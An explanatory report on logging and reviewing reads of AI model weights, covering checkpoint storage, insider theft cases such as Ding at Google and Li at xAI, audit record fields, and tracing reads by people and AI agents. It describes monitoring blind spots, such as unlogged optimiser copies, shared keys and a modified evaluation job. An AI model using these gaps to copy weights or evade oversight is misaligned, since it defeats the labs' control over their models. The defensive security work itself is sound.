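# Logging and reviewing who reads AI model weights

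## What does it mean to log a read of model weights, and why do it?

Logging a read of model weights means recording each time a person or program opens, downloads or copies the files that hold a trained AI model. The weights are the model's learned parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest models have a trillion or more of them, and they are stored in files like any other data. Anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model without the permission of the company that made it. NIST's *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023), a draft from the US standards agency, defines a log as a record of events that occur within an organisation's computing assets. A read event is a log entry for one access to a weight file, and an audit trail is a set of entries complete enough to reconstruct who did what, in what order.

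Training a model costs far more than running it, which gives people a reason to steal the weights. The US research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Newer models have long since overtaken both. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centres, adds that a thief can strip out the safety training a company put in before release.

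RAND's report defines five security levels, from SL1, where a system can probably stop amateurs, to SL5, where it could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Protection against insiders starts at SL3, as does protection against cybercrime syndicates.

An insider is an employee, contractor or partner who misuses access that the organisation gave them. Insiders don't have to break in, so a record of ordinary, permitted reads is especially important in their case. The same record helps against an outsider who has stolen an employee's password, because the storage system can't distinguish the two.

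### How big the files are

Suppose an example lab has a model with one trillion parameters. If it stores each parameter as a 16-bit (2-byte) number, the weights take up 2 terabytes (TB).

During training the lab also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, often with the extra data needed to resume from that point after a crash. Most of the extra data belongs to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and it takes up far more space than the weights do. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TierCheck* that, in a common way of training with the widely used optimiser Adam, the weights take 2 bytes per parameter and everything else takes 12.

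| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Example lab |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of recent adjustments (first moment) | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of their squares (second moment) | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

Other sources give similar figures. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives 980 GB for the checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model, or 14 bytes per parameter. MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, uses 15 TB for a one-trillion-parameter model and attributes 13.2 TB of it to the optimiser. Training won't restart properly without the optimiser data, as *DataStates-LLM* (2026) points out, so the lab can't drop it to save space.

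A thief who only wants to run the model can ignore most of this and take the 2 TB. But the 32-bit master copy in the second row of the table is also a full set of weights, at higher precision than the 16-bit files the lab thinks of as "the model". If the lab logs reads of the 16-bit files but not of the optimiser files next to them, someone can read a complete copy of the model without being logged.

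### Where a checkpoint goes

The example lab's model is too big for one chip, so the lab splits it across thousands, and each process writes its own piece of the checkpoint, called a shard, to storage. The MLCommons benchmark uses 1,024 processes for a model of this size, and each writes one or more files. With that layout, a single read event covers at most a thousandth of the checkpoint, and copying all of it generates at least a thousand events.

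The shards usually go first to a parallel file system such as Lustre, which is storage that all the machines in a cluster share and read as ordinary files. Checkpoints accumulate quickly. MLCommons estimates, from the failure rates Meta published for its Llama 3 training run, that a cluster of 16,000 accelerators (the chips that do the training) should save about 155 checkpoints a day to avoid losing too much work. Lockwood (2025), of the storage company VAST Data, analysed more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 real training runs, an average of over 2,000 per run. Labs don't need to keep them all, but *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of training on 504 GPUs, reports that checkpoint files were the main reason storage use grew.

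From there the lab copies some checkpoints to a bucket, which is a container in a cloud object store such as Amazon S3. Programs fetch files from a bucket by network request rather than through an ordinary file system. Object stores scale more easily and are now a common place to keep checkpoints. The original stays on the cluster, so the same weights are now in two kinds of storage, each with its own way of recording reads.

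Then other jobs start reading. Evaluation jobs load a checkpoint to test how good the model has become. Post-training jobs load it to turn the raw model into a product, a process that *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) breaks down into steps such as fine-tuning, alignment and safety validation. Wan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ByteCheckpoint*, counted some of this traffic over six months at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. They counted only loads in which the new job spread the model over its chips differently from the job that saved it:

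- 1,870 loads to resume pre-training
- 13,080 loads to move a model to another stage or task
- 19,844 loads for evaluation

So roughly one load in twenty came from an interrupted pre-training run restarting. The count excludes restarts on an unchanged set of chips, and ByteDance's platform also trains image and video models, many presumably much smaller than the example lab's. Even so, other jobs normally read these files often.

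Normal reads are also large and fast, so a security team can't treat a read as suspicious for its size and speed alone. When the 504-GPU cluster started a training session, it read checkpoints and training data from storage at around 230 GB per second. At that speed, reading the example lab's 2 TB of weights would take about nine seconds.

The finished model goes to inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, and each group of them loads the full 2 TB when it starts up. RAND warns that researchers also copy the weights to a separate server to work on them, so an organisation's internal network may hold multiple untracked copies. According to Thiergart, some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops as of May 2025, though she expected labs to cut back on this. A log on the original storage will record the copying, but anything that happens to the copy afterwards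 is recorded only if the second machine keeps a log too.

Programs make most of these reads under service accounts, which belong to a program or job rather than a named person. A log entry that lists an evaluation job doesn't show who launched the job or whether someone else used its credentials. AI systems add to the number of non-human users. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) models a lab whose internal coding agents have access to some of its systems, and whose deployed model occasionally gets access to relatively sensitive internal resources as part of its work.

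### Why reads matter more than writes here

For much of what an organisation stores, the obvious fear is that someone will change or delete it. People tend to notice that kind of damage. If an intruder wipes a checkpoint, the next job that needs it fails, and an engineer investigates and may be able to restore it from a backup.

Copying model weights leaves the original unchanged, and every job that depends on it keeps running. Without a record of the read, nothing inside the lab shows that a theft took place. By RAND's count, a leading model had leaked irretrievably at least once by 2024, or twice on a looser reading, and people learned of these leaks because the files appeared in public. A thief who keeps the copy private leaves no such evidence. Restoring a backup can't undo the theft, because the thief still has the copy.

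### Permission, record, review and limit

People often confuse four different controls. Suppose an engineer on the example lab's evaluation team copies the complete weights from a March checkpoint to another server late on a Saturday.

Access control determines whether her account can open the files. It can, because her job is to test checkpoints, so the copy goes through. Logging records that her account read those files at that time. In a review, a person or program uses the record to determine whether the read was proper, for example by checking whether an evaluation was running that weekend and whether that server normally holds weights. An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected environment, regardless of who sends it or why.

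A lab can have any one of these controls and still be exposed. Permissions don't help much against someone who holds them legitimately. NIST's *Audit Trails* (1997) notes that "Authorized access, of course, can be misused". A log that nobody reviews will record the Saturday copy, but nobody will act on it. Egress limits are different because they work even when nobody is paying attention. RAND suggests letting approved researchers run any code on the weights in a closed environment that lets out 1 GB of results per researcher per month. At that rate, one researcher would need 2,000 months, or about 167 years, to get 2 TB out.

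OpenAI has described similar protections for its own unreleased weights. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists approval by several people before anyone gets access, private network links, restrictions on outgoing traffic, and detection controls that the company doesn't disclose. The lab in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* has comparable protections, including limits on outgoing data and central monitoring with anomaly detection (software that flags unusual behaviour). Its designers meant these measures to stop only non-state actors and unsophisticated insiders, not a careful insider who knows what the monitoring looks for.

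Using a model is different from reading its weights. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through controlled interfaces, such as a chat product or an API (a connection for other software). A customer who types a question into a chatbot doesn't cause a read of the weight files, because the server loaded them when it started, perhaps weeks earlier. A company's record of prompts and answers is a separate log with different uses. It is relevant to another kind of theft, since an attacker can train an imitation on a model's answers without accessing the weight files.

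*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives an example of the kind of theft that read logs are meant to detect. A malicious insider with compromised credentials bypasses the interface and downloads the weights from the model registry, the catalogue where a company keeps its model versions. The paper recommends watching for downloads too large to be routine lookups, and for a jump in outgoing traffic soon after someone reads a lot of registry data.

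RAND judged that most uses of weights don't require reading them directly, and its SL3 benchmark would have authorised staff work through interfaces that make copying hard. That would make logs much easier to review, because each remaining direct read would stand out. It would also make researchers' work harder, because, as RAND concedes, popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights.

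### What the record is for

The first purpose is deterrence. NIST argued in 1997 that users are less likely to try to get round security policy if they know a log will record their actions, and RAND's SL3 benchmark includes telling employees that their interactions with the weights are monitored for the same reason. The argument is plausible and telling staff costs almost nothing, though NIST offered no data on the size of the effect. Logging is probably least likely to deter people who expect to be out of reach by the time anyone reviews the log.

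Detection is harder because each action can be permitted while the overall pattern is odd. NIST's examples still apply: a clerk in a personnel office who prints far more records than the average user, or an engineer who makes heavy use of an outgoing modem in the week before quitting. Reviewers also have very little time to catch a theft of weights, since a connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 2 TB in about 27 minutes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which uses RAND's levels to set its goals, likewise assumes that covert theft now takes minutes or hours, and aims to stretch that to days or years. Until a lab manages that, a reviewer who reads Saturday's log on Monday morning will detect a theft only after it is complete.

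The remaining reason to log reads is that the records can help an investigation months later. Suppose the example lab learns in June that someone else has a copy of its March checkpoint. Investigators can use the read events for that checkpoint as a starting list of accounts and to rule people out. They can also check what else a suspect account opened to work out how much the lab has lost. This only works if the lab kept the March records and the log covered every place where the checkpoint was stored. If the lab logged only reads from its bucket and the thief copied the checkpoint from the cluster's file system, the list won't include the account used for the theft.

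## Have insiders taken AI secrets, and what did the logs show?

Insiders have taken AI secrets several times, but there is no confirmed public case of an employee copying unreleased weights from a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable models). In the two best-documented cases, employees took, or allegedly took, chip documentation and source code. The best-known leaks of weights involved files that the company had already sent to outsiders.

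Court papers give exact dates for some of these events, so readers can work out how long a company took to notice and what alerted it.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains AI models. His job gave him access to confidential documents about the data centres' chips and systems. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

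He copied the contents of the original files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Google had data loss prevention software, which watches for confidential data leaving a network, but the PDFs got past it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's March 2024 press release, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. That's plausible, because a PDF made from a note is a new file without the name, label or history of the original.

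Google had plenty of records. It logged employees' file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It also kept a database of badge scans, login addresses and two-factor authentication, which both software and human analysts checked regularly. The indictment gives these dates for what happened next:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2023 | Ding pitches his own AI company to investors in Beijing |
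| 2 December | He uploads more Google files, to a second personal account |
| 8 December | Google has detected the new upload and questions him; he signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
| 14 December | He books a one-way flight to Beijing |
| 26 December | He resigns |
| 29 December | Google learns of the Beijing pitch, locks his laptop, searches his network history and finds the uploads from 2022 and 2023 |

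Google took 19 months to discover the first upload and nearly eight months to discover the last one in that series. It caught the December upload within six days, which suggests the monitoring worked at least some of the time. But the investigator who questioned Ding on 8 December apparently didn't know about the earlier uploads, and Ding didn't mention them. Google already had the records it needed to find those uploads, but didn't search the records until three weeks later, after learning about the pitch.

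The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, issued on the day of the verdict, states that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He had already signed the statement by then. If Google had searched his full history on 8 December instead of three weeks later, it might have been able to act before he made that second copy.

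Google's badge log also falsely placed Ding at work in the US while he was in China, because another employee had scanned Ding's badge at the entrance of a Google building. Investigators discovered this by watching the security footage. A badge log records only which badge was used, and a read log likewise records only which account was used, even if someone else borrowed it.

U.S. Department of Justice prosecutors counted more than 500 files in the 2024 indictment and more than 1,000 in a new indictment in February 2025. At the trial in January 2026, they told the jury that Ding had transferred over 14,000 files, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), although the alleged trade secrets were in 105 documents. These figures probably count different things. Still, a company that has just discovered a theft should expect its first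 estimate of how much was taken to be wrong.

The defence mainly disputed whether the documents were secret. Ding's lawyer argued that much of the technology was already in public patents, and that one document marked "Confidential" was a picture of a cartoon. Transfer logs can't show whether a document was secret. The same argument would be much harder to make about unreleased weights, which have no public version.

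The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August 2026 the judge let the theft counts stand but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of one day less than a year and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

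None of the trade secrets in the case were model weights. Ding pasted text and diagrams into a notes app, which wouldn't work for 2 TB of weights. A weight thief has to move whole files or large pieces of them, which gives a monitoring system more to detect. The delay is more worrying, because Google missed a year of uploads despite having logs, software and analysts.

### Xuechen Li at xAI

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, discovered an alleged theft much faster. The details come from xAI's *Complaint* (2025), which opened a civil suit against Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers. They are one side's account, although xAI says Li admitted the copying in a handwritten statement with his lawyer present.

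Li helped develop and train Grok and had access to every part of xAI's technology. On 25 July 2025, according to the complaint, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. That same day, he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On 1 August, his last day, he certified in writing that he had returned all of xAI's documents.

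xAI found the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from its security software. That was 17 days after the copying and 10 days after Li left, but eight days before he was due to start at OpenAI.

xAI alleges that Li tried to cover his tracks by deleting his browser history and system logs, and by renaming and compressing the files before uploading them. The security software's logs survived, presumably because they were stored somewhere he couldn't delete them. xAI might have found nothing if it had relied on records kept on the laptop.

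This is the clearest known example of log review working as intended, but the software did not stop the upload, though it was designed to prevent data theft as well as detect it. xAI also reviewed the logs on its usual schedule, even though Li's resignation was an obvious reason to look sooner. A check of his recent activity on 28 July would have covered the upload three days earlier, and he would still have been an employee.

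The logs were also of little help once the files had left the company. xAI sent Li a demand letter on the day it found the copying, and xAI says he changed the password to the most important account that same day. He later agreed to let investigators search his accounts and devices, but his lawyer said he didn't remember the new password. xAI's investigators then found other accounts he hadn't disclosed, so xAI couldn't check where all the copies were or whether anyone else had them.

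xAI counts model weights among its trade secrets, but its more specific allegations concern source code, the program text that engineers write. In a separate suit against OpenAI, it alleged that Li had uploaded all of Grok's source code to his personal iCloud and GitHub accounts, according to a summary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. The same filing alleges that a second employee copied code by AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files wirelessly between nearby devices. AirDrop sends files directly from one device to the other, so a monitor on the company's network wouldn't record the transfer. Only software on the laptop itself could do that.

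In June 2026, a judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI for the second time and didn't allow xAI to amend it again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains that the judge viewed as routine the hiring questions that xAI considered encouragement to steal. The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and didn't decide xAI's claims against Li.

### LLaMA and Mistral

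The weights of Meta's LLaMA and of a model by the French company Mistral leaked, but each company had already given the files to outsiders.

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with up to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers, approving applications case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. Meta has never publicly identified the person responsible, who was presumably an approved researcher or someone who got the files from one.

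Download logs wouldn't have helped Meta much here. Every approved researcher was supposed to download the weights, so the log would list many people who had all done the same permitted thing. The leak happened on someone else's computer, which Meta didn't log.

The Mistral leak was similar. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and people who tried it noticed that it closely resembled Mistral's own models. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that it was an older Mistral model. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access.

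Mensch also wrote that the leaked copy was watermarked, meaning that Mistral had hidden an identifying pattern in it. He didn't explain how the watermark worked or whether Mistral used it to trace the leak. In principle, a company can put a different mark in each customer's copy and use it to tell which customer's copy leaked. A download log isn't enough to identify the source when several customers have downloaded the same model.

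In April 2026 an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's unreleased model Mythos Preview but, as far as is known, didn't copy its weights. The group got in through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on protecting models that companies use internally. Logs of who reads the weights wouldn't normally show this kind of use.

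### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of planting a recording device in a conference room. He is presumed innocent, and nobody has alleged that he took weights. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that he remains in detention.

The evidence includes workplace records that few people would think of as security logs. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, OpenAI found the recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The criminal complaint alleges that the engineer had repeatedly used a productivity tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms, and the rooms' capacities and calendars. Security cameras had recorded him near the room about six times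 in September, although he was not authorized to enter it. The room had no camera until OpenAI added one, which recorded him checking behind the television.

Employees look up meeting rooms all the time, so anyone reviewing those queries in September probably wouldn't have found them suspicious. They became useful after someone found the device. Many reads of model weights probably also look normal until an investigator has a particular person or date in mind.

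OpenAI said it had no indication so far that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. That statement is strong evidence if OpenAI records every read of its weights, including reads of copies on research machines, and has checked the records for his account, but much weaker if some reads go unrecorded. The company didn't say which records it had checked.

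### How the cases came to light

The table separates Ding's two sets of uploads because Google found them in different ways.

| Case | What was taken | By whom | Time to discovery | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, 2022–23 | Chip and data-centre documents | Employee | 19 months from first upload | Chance: Google learned of his pitch, then searched its logs |
| Ding, December 2023 | Further Google files | Employee | 6 days at most | Monitoring of uploads |
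| Li, 2025 (alleged) | Source code | Employee | 17 days | Routine log review |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Unknown, presumably a trusted outsider | About a week from release | Publication |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights | Customer's employee (trusted outsider) | Unknown | Publication |
| OpenAI recorder, 2026 (alleged) | Nothing known; possibly conversations | Employee | A few days | Discovery of the device |

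Log review or monitoring gave the first sign in two of the six cases in the table. In both, an employee had uploaded files from a company's network. In both weight leaks, the first sign was that the files were already on the internet. There is no public example of a lab catching a theft of weights from its read logs.

### Why the lack of known cases is weak evidence

Employees may have stolen unreleased weights without the public learning of it, because a theft becomes known only if the lab notices it and someone then makes it public. A lab might miss a theft because it didn't log the read, or because nobody reviewed the log. It might also notice the theft and handle it privately. The public knows about Li because xAI chose to sue him.

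How much the lack of publicly known thefts tells us depends on how often thefts become public. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that five insiders have copied weights from frontier labs, and each theft independently has a 10% chance of becoming public. The chance that the public has heard of none of them is 0.9^5, or about 59%. If each theft had a 90% chance of becoming public, that chance would be one in 100,000. The lack of known cases would then be strong evidence that five thefts hadn't happened, whereas at the 10% rate it is very little evidence. Nobody outside the labs knows which rate is closer to the truth, and a lab that doesn't log reads can't know either.

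Slow discovery adds to the problem. Ding's first upload took about 19 months to discover. At that pace, a theft from May 2025 would not be discovered until December 2026.

Thefts by people who leak models for attention or out of principle are probably rare, since no such cases are known. These people want others to download the model, as with LLaMA, and an unreleased frontier model on a public website would be hard to miss. The lack of known cases is very weak evidence that nobody has quietly sold weights to a competitor or a government.

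## What should a record of a read contain, and how is it tied to a person?

A useful record of a read has eight fields: who read the weights, which weights they read, when, from where, how much, with what software, why, and whether the read worked. A storage system can fill in some of these by itself, but most reads run under service accounts, so a lab has to combine several logs to find the person's name.

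### The eight fields

The table compares the fields with AU-3, the part of NIST's SP 800-53 that sets out what an audit record should contain. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for US government systems, and many companies use it too.

| Field | Question it answers | Does AU-3 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which person is responsible, and which program acted for them? | Yes, but a program's name is enough |
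| Checkpoint | Exactly which weights did the program read? | Partly: a file name is enough |
| Time | When did the read start and finish? | Yes |
| Source machine and network | Which computer asked for the data? | Yes |
| Bytes read | How much of the checkpoint did it get? | No |
| Job or tool | What task was the read part of? | Partly: an identifier for the process |
| Approval or stated reason | Why was the read supposed to happen? | No |
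| Outcome | Did the read succeed? | Yes |

A record should identify a checkpoint by a content hash rather than by file name, because researchers often rename and copy checkpoints. A log entry for a file called "test3/part-0001" could refer to a piece of the lab's best model. A content hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the contents of a file, and changing a single byte of the file gives a completely different fingerprint. If a checkpoint consists of 1,000 files, the lab can hash each file and then hash the list of 1,000 hashes to get one fingerprint for the whole checkpoint.

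It makes sense to calculate the hashes once, when a job saves the checkpoint or someone copies it. Hashing the file again at every read would be slow, since a processor core that hashes 1 GB per second needs more than half an hour for 2 TB. The lab can keep a catalogue of the file hash at each location and look up the location when it reviews a read.

Hashes identify exact bytes, so they change if someone converts the weights from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers or splits them into 500 files instead of 1,000, even though the model is practically the same. So the catalogue also has to record which checkpoint each version came from.

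The number of bytes a job read doesn't always show how much of the model it read. If a model is stored as 1,000 files of 2 GB each, a job that reads every file once and a job that reads one file 1,000 times both read 2 TB, but only the first has the whole model. The record should therefore include which files the job read, and which part of each file it read if it didn't read all of it.

A stated reason for a read gives a reviewer something to check. If the reason was an evaluation, there should be evaluation results. The reason doesn't prove anything by itself, because a thief can make one up.

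Each attempted read is worth recording with its outcome, whether it succeeds or fails. If someone tries to open twenty checkpoints and gets into one, a log of successes would omit the nineteen failures and contain only one normal-looking read.

### What NIST's controls leave open

AU-3 applies only to events that an organisation has decided to log. Under a separate control, AU-2, the organisation chooses those events and explains why they are adequate for investigating incidents afterwards. Logging file reads is optional. NIST gives the example of an organisation that can log every file access but does so only in specific circumstances, because constant logging could slow the system down. A lab could do the same and still follow AU-2, though it would have trouble explaining how it planned to investigate a theft of weights.

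AU-12 then requires the organisation's systems to produce the records it has chosen, with the contents AU-3 lists. The organisation also chooses which systems this covers, but FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, is stricter. Its *Audit and Accountability (AU)* applies AU-12 to at least every system and network component where audit logging is available. For a lab, that would include the cluster's file system as well as the bucket.

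The identity requirement is the weakest part for catching insiders. NIST accepts "user or process identifiers", so a record that lists only a service account meets the requirement. The optional AU-3(1) lets organisations record more information, and NIST suggests including the individual identities of people who use a group account.

An older NIST rule was closer to what a lab needs. SP 800-171, which sets requirements for contractors that handle sensitive government information, used to require that individual users' actions "can be uniquely traced to those users". The requirement that replaced this one has the same six items as AU-3, according to *03.03.02*, a csf.tools page that compares the versions.

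NIST also warns against recording too much, because extra information can mislead investigators, make relevant entries harder to find or expose people's habits. Even these eight fields show when each researcher works and on what, which is a good reason to restrict who can read the log.

### From a storage record back to a person

When a researcher runs a job on a cluster, five steps connect her to the read:

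1. She signs in. The identity system checks who she is, and records her username, her device and the time.
2. She submits a job to the scheduler, the software that decides which jobs run on which machines. The scheduler takes her name from her sign-in and not from anything she types.
3. The scheduler gives the job a number, and records who submitted it, what program it runs, which machines it uses and when it starts and stops.
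4. When the job starts, the scheduler requests a short-lived credential for it. This is a temporary key that lets the job open the weight files. The system that issues the key attaches the researcher's name and records that it did so.
5. The job uses the credential to read the weights. The storage system records the credential, and ideally the name attached to it.

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, can attach a person's name to what they do under a role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily. A request for a role can include a "source identity", a piece of text that identifies whoever is behind the request. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that this text stays attached to every action taken under the role. It carries over if the person or program uses that role to take on another, and nobody can change it along the way.

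AWS's sample log records show why this is necessary. The "userName" field contains a person's name, "Alice", when she uses her own user account, but it contains the role's name, "DevRole", when someone uses a role. Without the source identity, a reviewer who looks only at that record can't reliably tell who was using DevRole. The reviewer can look for the person in AWS's record of the request for the temporary credential, but that record may be in a different AWS account's log.

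AWS doesn't check that the source identity is true. If researchers could request the role themselves and enter any name, a thief could enter a colleague's. The lab can prevent this by allowing each user to enter only their own username, or by letting only the scheduler request the role. The log also leaves out the source identity when one of AWS's own services acts on a person's behalf, so a lab that moves weights with such a service has to identify the person some other way.

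Some storage systems cannot record an attached name. If such a system records an identifier for the credential, a reviewer can look up who the credential was for. Otherwise the reviewer has to work from the machine and the time. For example, the storage log shows that a certain machine read the file at 14:10:01, and the scheduler's log shows whose job was on that machine at that time.

This only works if one job had the machine to itself and the clocks agree. If Monday's first job ended at 14:10:00 and another person's job started at 14:10:02, a clock error of two or three seconds could attribute a read to the wrong person. NIST's optional control AU-12(1) combines records from different systems into one trail, with times that match to within a tolerance the organisation chooses. FedRAMP requires it only for Class D, the class with the most controls.

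### Where a shared account breaks the chain

Suppose the 12 members of the example lab's evaluation team share one permanent key to the weights. The storage log's entry for each read looks the same as before. But nobody requested a credential for a particular job, so no record connects the key to a person, and any of the 12 could have made a given read.

The network address sometimes helps identify who made the read. If the read came from a machine that was running one person's job, the scheduler's log shows whose. If it came from a server that nine members of the team were signed in to at the time, any of the nine could have made it. The thief may also be someone outside the team. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on AI agents and identity, points out that anyone who has a permanent key can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

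Short-lived credentials don't tie a read to a person if researchers share an identity earlier in the chain. Many teams would find an evaluation service convenient, where researchers request a test on a web page and the service submits the job for them. The scheduler receives all of these jobs from the service, so it issues a fresh credential for each one but puts the service's name on all of them. To tie each read to a person, the service has to pass on the name of the researcher who requested the test.

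Some jobs start automatically. For example, a lab might schedule a test of every new checkpoint at 2 am. The record should name the person who owns the schedule and whoever last changed it, since an insider could add a step to a nightly job and let it run unattended.

Even an unbroken chain of records identifies only an account, and someone other than its owner may have been using it, as with the borrowed badge in the Ding case. If a thief signs in with a researcher's stolen password, though, the sign-in record might show an unfamiliar device.

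### One evaluation job in full

Suppose Ana Moreno, a researcher at the example lab, wants to test the March model on maths problems. On Tuesday 14 April 2026 she submits an evaluation job. It runs on four machines and loads the full 2 TB of weights, which the lab stores as 1,000 files of 2 GB each. Four systems record this. The records here are invented, and real ones have many more fields.

| Log | Time (UTC) | Main contents |
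|---|---|---|
| Identity system | 08:58:12 | a.moreno signed in from laptop LT-417 with a password and security key; session S-9031 |
| Scheduler | 13:40:05 | a.moreno (session S-9031) submitted job 88213; program math-eval; model march-final; reason: ticket EV-302; started 13:52:30 on gpu-101 to gpu-104 |
| Credential issuer | 13:52:33 | Issued credential K7Q4 to the scheduler; role eval-reader; source identity a.moreno; session name job-88213; expires 14:07:33 |
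| Storage | 13:53:01 | eval-reader, with credential K7Q4, read march-final/part-0001; 2,000,000,000 bytes; address 10.4.0.101; success |

The storage log has another 999 entries like this one, and Moreno's name isn't in any of them. To find her, a reviewer looks up K7Q4 in the credential issuer's log, which gives her name and the job number. The scheduler's log for job 88213 gives the program, the reason and the session, and the identity system's log shows how she signed in. Software can do all this automatically and turn 1,003 records into one:

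| Field | Joined record | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | a.moreno, signed in with a security key; role eval-reader | Identity system, credential issuer |
| Checkpoint | March model, 16-bit weights, hash 9f3c…e1 | Checkpoint catalogue |
| Time | 13:53:01 to 13:54:41 | Storage |
| Source machine and network | gpu-101 to gpu-104, evaluation cluster | Storage, scheduler |
| Bytes read | 2 TB; all 1,000 files, once each | Storage |
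| Job or tool | Job 88213, math-eval | Scheduler |
| Approval or stated reason | Ticket EV-302, maths evaluation | Scheduler |
| Outcome | All reads succeeded | Storage |

The joined record makes it much easier to tell a proper read from an improper one. The engineer from earlier copied the March weights to another server on a Saturday night. If she had got hold of a credential for Moreno's role, her entries in the storage log would be nearly identical to Moreno's, with the same role, 1,000 files and 2 TB. But her joined record would have no job or ticket, and the machine would be outside the evaluation cluster. A lab can search for reads like this automatically by listing every read that doesn't match a job.

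A careful insider would avoid that by submitting a real job. If Moreno had added a line to her evaluation program that sent the weights to another server, all eight fields would be the same as in the table. Recording a hash of the program as well as its name would help, because a reviewer could then see that she had run a modified version. But researchers modify their programs constantly, so a changed hash alone wouldn't be suspicious. To detect the theft, the lab would need to monitor what left the four machines after the read.

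### When an AI agent starts the job

AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can do the researcher's part of this work. Suppose Moreno asks an agent to find out why the March model is worse at maths than the previous one. The agent decides to run an evaluation, writes the program and submits the job. What the logs contain depends on how the agent gets access:

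| The agent uses | Name in the logs | What a reviewer can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Moreno's own login | a.moreno | Whether Moreno or the agent submitted the job |
| An account that all agents share | research-agents | Which agent did it, and for whom |
| Its own identity, linked to Moreno | agent-5521 for a.moreno | Whether she asked for this particular read |

Letting an agent use a person's login is the easiest option to set up and the worst for attribution. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used standards for signing in, calls the sharing of logins between people and agents the most pressing security threat from agents today in its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026). Its members report that private equity firms have given AI assistants the logins of partners, and that agents at insurance companies decide claims while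 signed in as human staff. These are members' observations, not survey results, so they don't show how common the practice is.

Sharing a login also makes suspicious behaviour harder to detect. Anomaly detection compares an account's current activity with its past activity, and the OpenID Foundation notes that this assumes one user per account with fairly consistent habits. If an agent works all night and submits hundreds of jobs under Moreno's login, her account will no longer have a normal pattern, and a thief who uses it at 3 am won't stand out.

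The foundation mainly recommends that every agent have its own credentials, with a verifiable link to the person or organisation it works for, and that every log entry the agent generates include this link. NIST's blog post similarly recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. The post also warns that an agent running on a researcher's laptop under her account can do anything she can do, and that its commands look like hers.

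So the record of an agent's read needs some extra information:

- an identifier for that particular agent, and not just the name of the product
- the person it was working for
- the instruction that person gave
- any other agents that passed the task along
- whether a person approved the read itself

Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents, which makes the chain longer. The OpenID Foundation describes a request that goes from a person to her personal agent, then to a specialised agent and finally to an outside service, which may see only that the request came from "Agent D". The Foundation recommends that each agent pass on a record of where the request came from, along with only the permissions the task needs.

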